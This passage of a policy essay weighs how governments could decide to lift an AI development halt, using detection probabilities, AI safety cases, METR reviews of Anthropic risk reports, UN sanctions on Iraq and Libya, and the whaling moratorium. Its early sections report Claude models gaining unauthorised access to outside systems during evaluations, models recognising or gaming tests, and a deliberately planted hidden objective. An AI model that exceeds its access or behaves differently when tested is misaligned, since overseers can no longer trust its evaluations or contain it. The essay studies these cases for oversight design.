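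A search that finds no secret programme is stronger evidence that none exists if the inspectors were likely to detect one. Let p be the probability that a government gave to a secret programme before the search, and D the probability that the inspectors would detect a programme if one existed. After a search that finds nothing, the government's probability falls to p(1 − D)/(1 − pD). If p is 20%, it falls to about 2.4% when D is 90%, but only to about 11% when D is 50%. The inspectors would submit the same report in both cases, so a government that distrusts their methods can accept that they found nothing and still worry that a programme exists.

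A search of AI records can miss incidents if it leaves out some of the records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. The company noticed the omission only while collecting material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first-stage scan had flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

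The wider search found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that D was high. But they all came from evaluations built by one outside partner, so the search may have been less sensitive to other kinds of incidents. The reviewer was also a Claude model and may share blind spots with the models it was checking.

### Building and attacking a safety case

A safety case sets out the argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, so that others can challenge it. It divides that claim into narrower ones, gives evidence for each and states the assumptions that connect them. Britain has required safety cases from operators of offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people.

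In 2024, Joshua Clymer and three co-authors distinguished several kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy enough not to try. An argument from inability lapses when models become more capable, and resuming development means making them more capable.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a case of this kind about misalignment, with eight main claims. Among them are that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that safeguards would probably limit the harm, and that the company has considered the right dangers. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". The evidence for this claim comes from experience with earlier models,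 experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how the current models were trained, and tests of their alignment.

A critic can challenge the evidence for a claim, deny that the evidence supports the claim, or point to a danger that the case omits. Less obviously, a critic can challenge how the case combines its supports. Anthropic reaches no more than "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" from any one of the four supports, but "very unlikely" from all four together. That is reasonable if they can fail independently, as three separate methods of estimating yield can. If the same blind spot affects all four, combining them adds much less. The report lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which could distort the evidence from both the current alignment tests and the experience with earlier models.

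All this assumes that safety claims are precise enough to test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She wants outside evaluators to spend less effort checking safety cases and more producing evidence. If she is right, a treaty that made resumption depend on an approved safety case would require a document that nobody yet knows how to assess.

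### When the model is unlike the test

If a model behaves safely in all of 10,000 independent trials that resemble actual use, one can say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about 3 cases in 10,000. A million similar uses could still produce up to about 300 failures, which may be tolerable for rude answers but not for help with a biological weapon. The bound does not apply to uses that differ from the trials, and people will give the model tools, instructions and opportunities that the testers did not think of.

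The problem with the Nevada formula also applies to larger models. Researchers learn how test results relate to dangerous behaviour by studying the models they have, which under a halt are those below the ceiling. Applying that relationship to a model ten times larger assumes that the larger model resembles the smaller ones in the respects that matter. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

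A pass is also weaker evidence if the model recognises the test. If it behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, the result doesn't establish how it behaves at other times. This can happen without a plan to deceive. Training rewards models for doing well on exercises that resemble tests, and Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether companies have simply taught their models to game the alignment benchmarks. Suppose that tests catch nine out of ten seriously misaligned models when the model does not recognise the test, and none when it does. If half of such models recognise it, D falls from 90% to 45%. A government that initially put the chance of serious misalignment at 20% would still put it at 12% after a clean result, instead of 2.4%. Running more tests of the same kind would not help, because the error always makes the model look safer than it is.

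One remedy, similar to the calibration explosions, is to deliberately train a model to have a hidden flaw and see whether other researchers find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a model with a concealed objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. D therefore depends partly on how much access inspectors have. The method's weakness is that a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

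Ordinary use is another check on a model's safety, but a halt may remove it. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR thought the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the alignment tests, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence would not exist for a model that the agreement forbids anyone to train.

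### METR's review of October 2026

In October METR reviewed the misalignment part of the August report, in which Anthropic had raised its own rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave as their best guess that the rating was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause it. They relied much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, although most of the report's eight claims concern how likely misalignment is and how well the company would contain it.

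They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. In the terms above, they doubted that D was high. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they did not test the models themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments and kept its conclusions.

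Two governments deciding whether to raise a ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP could use this review to support opposite votes. One could quote the finding that the risk is low and vote to resume, while the other could quote the finding that the report cannot rule out misalignment and vote to hold. The second would have the better argument, since the finding of low risk rests mainly on the weakness of the present models, and the vote is about stronger ones. A technical body that reported only "low" or "high" would hide this, so it should also have to state which argument its finding depends on and up to what level of capability that argument holds.

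AI already has its own threshold dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the risk that AI systems take over AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Part of the difficulty is that, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based evaluations have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish strong models from stronger ones. Anthropic had also updated the threshold since its previous report, so anyone comparing the two reports needs to check which version each one applied.

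METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published report, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it the kind of evidence outsiders would most want to see. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators too, though she accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

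Rival states would find this harder than companies do. The evidence that could persuade China that an American laboratory is ready to resume might also help Chinese laboratories catch up. The test-ban negotiators faced a similar problem, because a cable placed next to a bomb to measure its yield can also pick up signals that reveal the bomb's design. Their 1990 protocol let the testing country use an "anti-intrusiveness device" to block those signals while visitors measured the yield. Inspectors of AI models would need a comparable way to get the evidence for a safety finding without learning the methods that made the model capable.

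## Who must prove what, and what happens if nobody decides

METR's reviewers thought that the risk was probably low but that Anthropic could not confidently rule out misalignment. If a technical body reached the same conclusion under a treaty, whether development could resume would depend on who had the burden of proof. If the governing council did not act on that conclusion, it would also depend on the treaty's default rule.

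Either rule can settle a dispute before anyone hears the evidence. If two governments must both agree to any change, and only one of them accepts the remaining risk, the default determines which one can get its way by voting no.

A drafter can also specify who must prove what but forget to specify what happens if nobody decides. Inspectors might then report that a developer has proved its case, but the halt would continue if the council never voted on the report. The United Nations had this problem in the 1990s with its sanctions on Iraq and Libya. Like a halt, the sanctions were supposed to end once certain conditions were met, and someone had to establish that they were.

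### Iraq: sanctions without an end date

The UN Security Council needs votes from nine of its 15 members to adopt a resolution, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, its *Resolution 687 (1991)* set out a different way to end each part of the sanctions on Iraq. The ban on buying Iraqi goods would end once the Council had approved a compensation programme and agreed that Iraq had "completed all actions" required for its disarmament. The Council would review the ban on selling most goods to Iraq every 60 days, in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices". The arms embargo would last until the Council decided otherwise.

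None of these exits had a date, and each required the Council to act. The Council reviewed the sanctions every 60 days, but if its members disagreed at the end of a review, the sanctions continued.

The legal scholar David Caron called the result a "reverse veto". A permanent member can normally use its veto to stop the Council from doing something new. Once a resolution without an end date is in force, that member can also use its veto to stop the other 14 from undoing it. Galbraith (2015) writes in *Ending Security Council Resolutions* that the American reverse veto prevented any easing of the sanctions on Iraq. It also protected the Gulf War resolutions from repeal, and the United States later cited them as a legal justification for invading Iraq in 2003. An AI halt could likewise be cited to justify force long after it was adopted if, like the MIRI draft, it permitted force against violators,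 because that permission would last as long as the halt did.

According to a critique published by the advocacy group GICJ, the wording of the resolutions made lifting sanctions a subjective or political decision, because Iraq had to complete "all" the actions and, under a later resolution, cooperate "in all respects". The complaint is fair, but better wording would not have been enough. Even with a perfectly clear list of actions, lifting the ban on Iraqi goods depended on the Council agreeing that Iraq had completed them, and a permanent member could block that agreement for any reason. Some refusals were reasonable, though, given that Iraq had hidden its biological weapons programme until 1995.

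### Libya: a suspension without a vote

The Council imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992 over the bombings of Pan Am flight 103 above Lockerbie, Scotland, and a French UTA flight above Niger. When it tightened them in Resolution 883 of November 1993, it said it was ready to review them "with a view to suspending them" if Libya took certain steps, which still left the decision to a later vote.

The Council went further in August 1998, after Britain and the United States had offered to let a Scottish court try the two Lockerbie suspects in the Netherlands. *Security Council resolution 1192 (1998) on Lockerbie case* provides that the sanctions "shall be suspended immediately if the Secretary-General reports" that the suspects have arrived for trial and that Libya has satisfied the French judicial authorities about the UTA bombing. According to the UN Security Council's record of *Resolution 1192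 (1998)*, the vote was unanimous, so every permanent member gave up its veto over the suspension in advance.

The Secretary-General's letter reached the Council at 2 p.m. New York time on 5 April 1999, and the suspension took effect at once. The Council formally took note of it three days later in a five-minute meeting, according to the United Nations' *Measures Against Libya Suspended on 5 April* (1999).

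The suspects' arrival was easy to confirm. The French condition required judgement, but the Council had named the people who would judge it, and the Secretary-General only had to pass on their answer. An AI treaty could copy this method by requiring, for instance, that a named inspectorate be satisfied with a laboratory's security. The parties would still argue over who the inspectors should be, but they would do so before anyone knew the result of the inspection.

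Ending the sanctions permanently took much longer. Libya also had to renounce terrorism and meet other demands, and the American government threatened to veto a resolution lifting the sanctions until it was satisfied that Libya had done so. Takeyh (1999), in *After Lockerbie*, doubted that this mattered much, because the Council would have needed a new resolution to reimpose the suspended sanctions. After the suspension, Libya's opponents, rather than its supporters, needed nine votes and no veto to change anything. European companies were already competing for a $5.5 billion gas contract, which gave their governments a reason to leave the sanctions suspended. In 2015 the Council chose the opposite default for Iran, known as snapback, under which sanctions return unless the members vote to continue the relief. In September 2025 a proposal to continue it received four of the nine votes it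 needed, according to Global Issues' *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025).

In August 2003 Libya told the UN Security Council that it had accepted responsibility for its officials' actions, renounced terrorism and arranged compensation for the Lockerbie families. France then threatened to veto the lifting of the sanctions (Arab News, *French Pressure Holds Up Vote On Lockerbie Sanctions*, 2003). It was negotiating to improve a $34 million settlement for the UTA bombing (UN News, *Security Council lifts sanctions against Libya imposed after Lockerbie bombing*). France's original demands, made in 1991, had concerned evidence and witnesses rather than compensation (United Nations, *Security Council Lifts Sanctions Imposed on Libya*, 2003), so the reverse veto let France ask for more than it had at first.

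France reached an agreement, and on 12 September the Council lifted the sanctions by 13 votes to none, with France and the United States abstaining. The American representative accused Libya of pursuing weapons of mass destruction, but the United States did not use its reverse veto to keep the sanctions in place, because Libya had met the UN's demands over Lockerbie.

The Libyan clause would not necessarily have suited Iraq. The suspects' arrival was a single public event, whereas Iraq had to show that its weapons no longer existed, which no official could have confirmed by simple observation. Britain and the United States also wanted the Lockerbie trial to happen. An automatic trigger works best for a condition that everyone can recognise and that the most reluctant party is willing to see met.

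A very specific condition can become impossible to meet. Later in 1999 the Council decided that certain sanctions on the Taliban would end once the Secretary-General reported that they had handed over Osama bin Laden. Galbraith points out that bin Laden's death made this impossible. An AI treaty that required a pass on one particular test could have the same problem if the test stopped being useful before any model had passed it.

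### How sure is sure enough?

A burden of proof is incomplete until the parties know how strong the proof has to be. Let p be the probability that development is unsafe, L the loss from a mistaken resumption and D the cost of a mistaken hold. (D no longer stands for the chance of detection.) A government that votes to resume suffers L with probability p, so its expected loss is pL. If it votes to hold, it suffers D with probability 1 − p, which gives an expected loss of (1 − p)D. Resuming is the better choice when pL is smaller than (1 − p)D, that is, when

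p < D/(D + L).

Suppose two governments have read the same reports and agree that p is 2%. The cautious government thinks a mistaken resumption would be 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken hold, so its threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, and it votes to hold. The eager government thinks it would be 20 times as bad, so its threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%, and it votes to resume. In units of D, the expected loss from holding is 0.98 for both governments, while the expected loss from resuming is 20 for the cautious government and 0.4 for the eager one. Both votes are sensible responses to the same evidence, given how each government weighs the two mistakes.

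Further evidence could lead them to agree, but it would have to be strong. Suppose a new test catches nine out of ten unsafe systems and never fails a safe one. A pass lowers p from 2% to about 0.2%, which is still twice the cautious government's threshold. Passing a second, equally accurate test would lower p to about 0.02% and satisfy that government, but only if the second test does not tend to miss the same unsafe systems as the first.

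When both governments must agree, the default decides the outcome for any p between 0.1% and 4.8%. If the halt lasts until both agree to lift it, the cautious government refuses and the halt continues. If it expires unless both agree to renew it, the eager government refuses and the halt ends. The negotiators who choose the default may therefore influence the outcome more than the scientists who later estimate p.

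A phrase like "sufficient evidence of safety" leaves out how sure the governments must be. Under the rule, the cautious government wants to be 99.9% sure that development is safe, and the eager one about 95%. In many civil lawsuits, the claimant only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. A treaty with that standard would let development resume at any p below 50%, which makes sense only if a mistaken resumption is no worse than a mistaken hold. The parties could instead write a threshold into the treaty, and they might find it easier to compromise at signing, before they know whether the evidence will meet it. They would still have to agree on who estimates p, and nobody has a settled method for that.

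### Waiting to learn, and racing an outsider

The analysis so far has assumed that the governments make a single, final choice. In practice, they can keep the halt in place now and resume development next year, but they may be unable to undo a catastrophe. This makes waiting more attractive if they expect to learn something in the meantime.

Suppose that continuing the halt for a year would lose a tenth of D if development is safe, and that researchers will know by the end of the year whether it is. The expected loss from waiting is then (1 − p) × 0.1D, and the threshold for resuming immediately falls to 0.1D/(0.1D + L). For the eager government, this is about 0.5% instead of 4.8%. If p is 2%, that government now prefers to wait, so the two governments agree on a year's halt although they still disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be.

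Their agreement depends on the research settling the question, which it might fail to do. In units of D, a year's delay means a loss of 0.098 for the eager government, while an answer would spare it the expected loss of 0.4 from resuming blindly. It should therefore wait only if it sees at least about a one-in-four chance that the year will settle the question. After several years without progress, it might reasonably put the chance lower. If the halt prevented safety research, this argument for waiting would fail from the start.

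The threshold rises instead if someone else may build the system anyway. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign the halt, while some less capable but not negligible states stay outside it. A signatory could also run a secret project. Let r be the probability that an outside or secret project goes ahead during the halt and takes the same risk p, and suppose that it would not go ahead if the parties resumed. Holding then avoids only a share 1 − r of the danger, and the threshold becomes D/(D + (1 − r)L).

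| Situation | Cautious government resumes if p is below | Eager government resumes if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| One final choice | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| A year's wait costs 0.1D and settles the question | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Even chance that an outsider takes the same risk | 0.2% | 9.1% |

When p is 2%, a 50% chance of an outside project doesn't change either government's vote. The cautious government would have to be about 95% sure of one before it preferred to resume. But the outsider may also be more reckless. If there were a 20% chance that the outsider would build its system, and a 10% chance that the system would then cause the catastrophe, the risk from holding would also be 2%. Even the cautious government would then vote to resume.

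That conclusion relies heavily on the assumption that resuming would stop the outsider. If the outsider would build its system regardless, the parties face the same outside danger whether they hold or resume, so the danger favors neither choice. If resuming helped the outsider, perhaps by letting it steal or copy the new methods, the danger would be a reason to hold. A government that invokes a foreign project should therefore have to show that the project exists and explain how resuming its own work would prevent the harm. It may refuse to show that the project exists, because the evidence will often come from its spies.

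The outside risk also means that the parties can't meet too rarely. Finke notes that developers plan to build the largest new data centres in as little as 12 months, and that the fastest construction so far took about four months. If nobody monitored outside construction, an outsider could start and finish a data centre between two annual council meetings.

### A halt that expires or one that lasts

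Supporters of an expiring halt can cite the sanctions on Iraq. If the halt needs renewal every few years, no single government can prolong it indefinitely, and those who want it to continue have to keep making their case. The UN Security Council began to set time limits on sanctions, and *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq* (Oette, 2002) presents this change as the end of unlimited sanctions. In 2001, the Council limited certain sanctions on Liberia to one year and said it would take Liberia's compliance into account when considering an extension.

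An expiry date may also make it possible to agree on a halt. According to Galbraith, governments hesitate to pass resolutions they may be unable to undo, and an easier exit makes hesitant members more likely to agree. The same should apply to a treaty that restricts a valuable technology. A five-year halt that both the United States and China accept protects people more than a permanent halt that either country refuses to join.

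The most serious objection is that expiry only transfers the reverse veto to the other side. When both governments must agree to renew, the one eager to resume can end the halt for everybody by doing nothing, even if p has risen since they signed. It does not have to argue that development is safe. Finke also expects lobbying to focus on the expiry date, and thinks the parties might have to restrict companies' preparations for it, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

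Supporters reply that a powerful government that no longer wants the halt will leave anyway, whatever the treaty's duration. This is partly right, but leaving openly is harder than letting a treaty expire. A departing government usually has to give notice and may have to explain itself. The other governments remain bound while they respond, whereas expiry releases every government at once.

One argument for a halt that lasts until the parties lift it is that they may never be able to reverse a mistaken resumption, whereas they can end a mistaken hold at the next meeting, though they can't recover what was lost during the delay. A lasting halt also stays in force if an election, a war or a trade dispute keeps the council from meeting, when nobody may be paying much attention to AI.

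Critics will answer that a government can keep such a halt in place for reasons that have nothing to do with safety, as France showed when it sought a better settlement from Libya. A country that leads in AI when the halt begins might want to keep its lead, while one that is behind might want time to catch up on chips. Either could say it was still worried about safety, and nobody could prove otherwise.

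An automatic trigger is the best reply. Galbraith divides a trigger clause into three parts: who can activate it, what standard they must apply and how soon it takes effect. In an AI halt, a technical body might report that a laboratory had installed specified security measures, and the ceiling would rise by a fixed amount 60 days later. No vote would be needed, so no government could demand an unrelated favour in exchange for one. But a trigger works better for security measures than for a judgement that superintelligence can be controlled. For the largest steps, where a mistake would be worst, the parties would probably still insist on a vote, so the reverse veto would remain.

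A lasting halt seems the better choice if the catastrophe would be irreversible, there is a fair chance of learning more, and triggers cover the smaller steps. The argument is weaker if research stalls or if resuming would forestall a reckless outsider. It also assumes that enough governments would sign on to a lasting halt. If they would not, a halt that expires is better than none, and its length should depend on how long the research is likely to take.

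Finke proposes a halt that expires, with five years to agree on the conditions for resuming and an optional two-year extension. Since an extension needs agreement too, a government eager to resume could reject every proposed condition, reject the extension and let the halt expire. If the halt continued by default, a cautious government would have the same incentive to reject the conditions. Finke suggests that a designated group of signatories could approve the conditions if unanimity seems too unlikely. Governments outside the group could then no longer block them, but each government inside it still could if the group had to be unanimous.

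## What expert panels can settle: the whaling moratorium

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which regulates whaling under a 1946 treaty, adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling that lasts until its member governments lift it. The governments that adopted it promised that science would inform their decision. The Commission's scientists then spent eight years developing a method for setting safe catches and recommended it unanimously, but the moratorium is still in force.

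### What the governments promised

The International Whaling Commission used to set catch limits from its Scientific Committee's best estimates of the size and productivity of each stock, meaning the whales of one species in one area. The data were poor, and the committee struggled to agree on how the stocks were doing. Kirkwood and Smith, in *Assessing the Precautionary Nature of Fishery Management Strategies*, call this one of the major reasons for the moratorium. Kirkwood had chaired the committee in the late 1980s. In its own history of the dispute, the Commission gives governments' "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling" as a second reason.

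Only the first reason is reflected in the text of the moratorium, which Morishita (2013) reproduces in full in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium*. Commercial catch limits for all stocks "shall be zero" from the 1985/86 season onwards. The Commission will keep the rule under review, "based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990 at the latest, it will carry out a "comprehensive assessment" of how the decision has affected the stocks and consider changing the rule and setting other limits.

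The Commission thus had to carry out an assessment and consider changes, but it did not have to make any. The text gives no stock size at which whaling may resume, and if the governments fail to agree, the catch limit stays at zero. *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission* (1995) points out that lifting the moratorium takes the same three-quarters majority as adopting it. The 1982 vote to adopt it was 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions.

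Many supporters described the measure as temporary. Spain called it an interruption rather than a total ban. A year earlier, Britain had said that it had in mind "a moratorium and not a permanent ban". It might consider lifting the ban if someone showed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that whalers could safely take some whales, and if satisfactory methods of killing them were available. Britain had announced this standard of proof and the condition about cruelty before the vote, but neither is in the moratorium's text.

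### A rule tested on imaginary whales

The committee doubted it would ever get better data, so it looked for a rule that would set safe catches even when the data were bad. That rule became the Revised Management Procedure.

The Commission first had to define "safe". It agreed on three objectives: stable catch limits, an acceptably low risk of depleting a stock below 54% of carrying capacity (the number of whales its environment can support), and the highest continuing catch. The second took priority, so a rule had to protect the stocks before anyone compared the catches it allowed. Kirkwood and Smith call the 54% figure "essentially arbitrary", but once the governments had accepted it, the scientists had a question they could answer.

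The scientists could not experiment on real whales, so they used simulated ones. A computer program created a whale population, subjected it to a history of catches and generated survey results with the kinds of error that real surveys have. The candidate rule set a catch limit using only the survey results and the catch records. The program then removed that many whales, the population grew or shrank, and the cycle continued for 100 simulated years. The scientists repeated each scenario at least 100 times.

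Suppose an area can support 10,000 whales but has only 5,000. At 50% of capacity, the catch limit should be zero. If surveys overestimate the population by a fifth, the rule uses an estimate of 6,000, or 60% of capacity, and may allow some whaling. The scientists recorded how low a stock could fall while a rule still permitted catches, and how much whaling delayed its recovery. A mistaken quota would hardly delay recovery if it were a few whales, but might if it were several hundred.

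The base-case trials used conventional assumptions about whale populations and unbiased surveys. The harder trials, called robustness trials, broke those assumptions by simulating biased surveys, inaccurate catch records, epidemics, or decades of environmental deterioration. Scientists from whaling and non-whaling countries had proposed competing formulas, and by 1991 there were five candidates. All five performed satisfactorily, but their results differed much more in the robustness trials than in the base cases. The committee preferred Justin Cooke's formula, which automatically lowered the catch limit when the data were less precise.

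The resulting rule was very cautious. Morishita cites the fisheries scientist Doug Butterworth's view that almost all the world's fisheries would have to close if the same rule applied to them. Even so, simulation could not prove that the rule was safe under all possible conditions. Kirkwood and Smith concede that, for any rule, one can nearly always find a hypothesis under which it fails, so scientists still have to judge which hypotheses are credible.

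### The Commission refuses, then accepts

In 1992 the Commission accepted a draft of the procedure. In May 1993, at its Kyoto meeting, it declined to adopt the finished version, and Philip Hammond, the British scientist who chaired the committee, resigned. In his letter, which Morishita reprints, he asked what the point of the committee was if its unanimous recommendations "on a matter of primary importance are treated with such contempt". He also complained that some commissioners had quoted the committee's report out of context to justify their refusal on scientific grounds.

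Adopting the procedure would not have ended the moratorium. Hammond stressed this in The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, which reported that the Commission would still have had to debate humane killing and international observers. The Commission refused to endorse a finding even though it would have kept full control of the decision. Governments that opposed whaling may have feared that accepting the science would force them to defend the moratorium on other grounds.

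*Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a letter in reply published in The Independent, asked whether Hammond expected a minority of whaling nations to dominate the Commission. It added that nobody outside the committee had shown that its simulations were right. The first point confuses the committee's finding with the Commission's decision, but the second is reasonable. Even when a panel is unanimous, outsiders may want to know whether anyone else has checked its work.

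The US National Marine Fisheries Service soon reviewed the procedure, and the committee concluded that it had dealt with all the concerns that arose from the review. In its 1994 *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme*, the International Whaling Commission accepted that the procedure "completes the main scientific component" of a system for managing whaling. It also decided that nobody should use the procedure until the Commission had agreed on the rest of the system, including inspection, and confirmed that the moratorium still applied.

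That year the Commission also created a sanctuary in the Southern Ocean, where the ban on commercial whaling applies "irrespective of the conservation status" of the stocks. At about the same time, it accepted a way to calculate safe catches, but no such calculation could affect the ban in the sanctuary.

### Twelve years of talks about inspection

There was good reason to ask for inspection, because the Commission recorded in the same 1994 resolution that the Soviet Union had significantly under-reported its catches, including substantial numbers of blue, humpback and right whales. A limit of 300 whales offers little protection if a fleet takes 600 and reports 300, however carefully scientists have tested the procedure that set the limit.

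A working group began drafting the rules in 1994. By 2001 governments were still arguing over how many international observers to require, how to track vessels, how quickly whalers should report their catches, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, and who would pay. In 2004 the Commission's chairman, Henrik Fischer of Denmark, proposed a package in which the moratorium would lapse on a set date, whaling would be limited to national waters for an initial period of perhaps five years, and observers or inspectors would travel on all boats where practical. Some governments thought the package a good basis for further work, while others rejected its link to lifting the moratorium or found the checks too weak.

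The International Whaling Commission's *Report of the Revised Management Scheme Working Group* (2005) records that, for every element of the package, at least some countries opposed the chairman's version. The group decided to develop further options rather than seek compromises, and for most elements it ended up with more options than before.

One dispute concerned a monitoring device that Norway was testing, known as the blue box. It combined satellite positioning with sensors that registered when a whaler fired a harpoon and hauled a whale aboard, and it cost less than £8,500. Norway wanted it to replace the inspector on each vessel. New Zealand objected that the box could not identify a whale's species, and Norway replied that whalers took DNA samples from every animal. Britain, Australia and others wanted information the box could not provide, much of it about how the whales died, such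 as the number of rifle shots and the time to death. Details about how the whales died matter for animal welfare, but they have little to do with whether a fleet exceeds its limit.

Morishita, who worked at a Japanese government fisheries institute, says that whenever the whaling side accepted a condition, its opponents proposed another. Morishita says the opponents blamed the whaling countries for resisting international observers and refusing to pay. The 2005 record partly supports both sides. Japan denied that the Commission had any authority over trade, which made it harder to trace illegal meat, and Norway wanted the moratorium removed as soon as the parties agreed on a scheme. But a finished scheme would have removed the main agreed obstacle to whaling, so governments that opposed whaling had little reason to finish it. At the 2005 meeting Japan proposed a scheme that would have lifted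 the moratorium, and lost by 29 votes to 23. The following year the working group reported an impasse and recommended no further collective work.

The Commission's chair and vice-chair proposed a different bargain in 2010. For ten years, the moratorium would stay in the text, but the Commission would accept existing whaling in exchange for substantially smaller catches under its control. It failed too. Morishita blames campaign groups, which portrayed the bargain as the end of the moratorium, and governments that lost nothing at home by opposing whaling.

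### How the whaling states went their own way

The treaty lets a government exempt itself from a new rule by lodging an objection. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did so after 1982, according to SeafoodSource's *Japanese commercial whaling to resume in July*. Norway resumed commercial whaling under its objection in 1993, the year the Commission turned down the procedure. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that opposes whaling, puts the first catch at 157 minke whales and the peak, in 2014, at 763. It adds that Norway has not required the blue box on its whaling vessels since 2023.

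Iceland had voted against the moratorium but was not among the objectors. It later left the Commission and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation that exempted it from the moratorium. The members accepted the reservation by 19 votes to 18, according to the International Whaling Commission's *2002 Special Meeting*. In return, Iceland promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while the inspection talks were making progress. The talks reached their impasse in 2006, and Iceland resumed commercial whaling that autumn. Iceland had in effect set its own condition for resuming and judged for itself when the condition was met.

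Japan withdrew its objection and for decades caught whales under the treaty's exemption for scientific research, although the World Court ruled against its Antarctic programme in 2014. Earth Island Institute's *IWC Rejects Japan's Push for Commercial Whaling* reports that Japan tried again to reopen commercial whaling in 2018 and lost by 41 votes to 27. That December, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2018) announced that the country would leave the Commission. The ministry complained that the Commission had never properly considered modifying the moratorium, though it was legally obliged to do so by 1990.

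Japan left the IWC on 30 June 2019, began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day, and stopped whaling in the Antarctic. The Government of Japan's *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020) commits the country to hunting only species that the Scientific Committee has assessed as abundant and to calculating its catch limits with the Revised Management Procedure. The committee's method thus came into use outside the IWC, which had commissioned it, but without the international inspection that was supposed to accompany it.

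*End Commercial Whaling* (Environmental Investigation Agency, 2024) reports that Japan, Norway and Iceland killed more than 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024. The moratorium has been far from a complete halt, although Norway alone killed about 2,000 minke whales a year before it. Most governments still support the moratorium. At the International Whaling Commission's meeting in Hobart, which ended in October 2026, Antigua and Barbuda and four other states proposed a way to return to commercial whaling. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) reports that Grenada withdrew the proposal on the last day.

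### Was the condition met?

In Morishita's view, the condition for resuming whaling was met and then replaced. Governments had suspended whaling because the science was too uncertain to set limits. Scientists then produced a procedure that allowed for the uncertainty, and the Commission accepted it, but opponents made resumption depend on a new set of rules. Morishita writes that the 1982 text and the procedure together are arguably "a prescription for the resumption of whaling".

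That goes further than the wording, which obliges the Commission only to consider other limits. Morishita also concedes that requiring inspection is logical, since whalers may exceed a limit that nobody enforces. After the Soviet fraud, a government could believe every simulation result and still say that catches would not be safe. This reading explains the demand for observers and DNA registers well, but it does not explain the sanctuary or the Animal Welfare Institute's opposition to any return to the talks. The institute, another campaign group, argued in *IWC68 in Portoroz, Slovenia* (2022) that returning would defy a declaration on the Commission's future role that its members had adopted in 2018.

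For some governments, the real objection is to whaling itself. The UK Government's *The International Whaling Commission* states that Britain opposes all whaling except limited subsistence hunting by aboriginal communities. No estimate of whale numbers could change a vote based on that view. Governments are entitled to hold it and to change their minds, and attitudes to whaling had been part of the dispute since 1982. But the whaling states had been told the ban was temporary, and they spent years negotiating over inspection with some governments that no inspection scheme would have satisfied.

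People can also treat the existence of a halt as evidence that it is needed. In 2000 Japan asked the parties to the convention on trade in endangered species to relax its restrictions on Antarctic minke whales. According to Morishita, the convention's secretariat found that the stocks did not meet the biological criteria for the strictest category, but recommended rejecting the request because the whaling moratorium was still in force.

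An AI agreement could have the same problem. Some supporters of a halt want proof that superintelligence would be controllable, while others oppose building it even if it is. If the treaty mentions only safety, the second group will have to present its objection as doubt about the evidence, and researchers could spend years answering doubts that were never the real reason for that group's votes. The Statement on Superintelligence asks for public buy-in separately from scientific consensus. Drafters could also separate the two questions by having experts report on safety and governments vote openly on whether they want the technology.

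### Why the same committee agreed on one question and split on another

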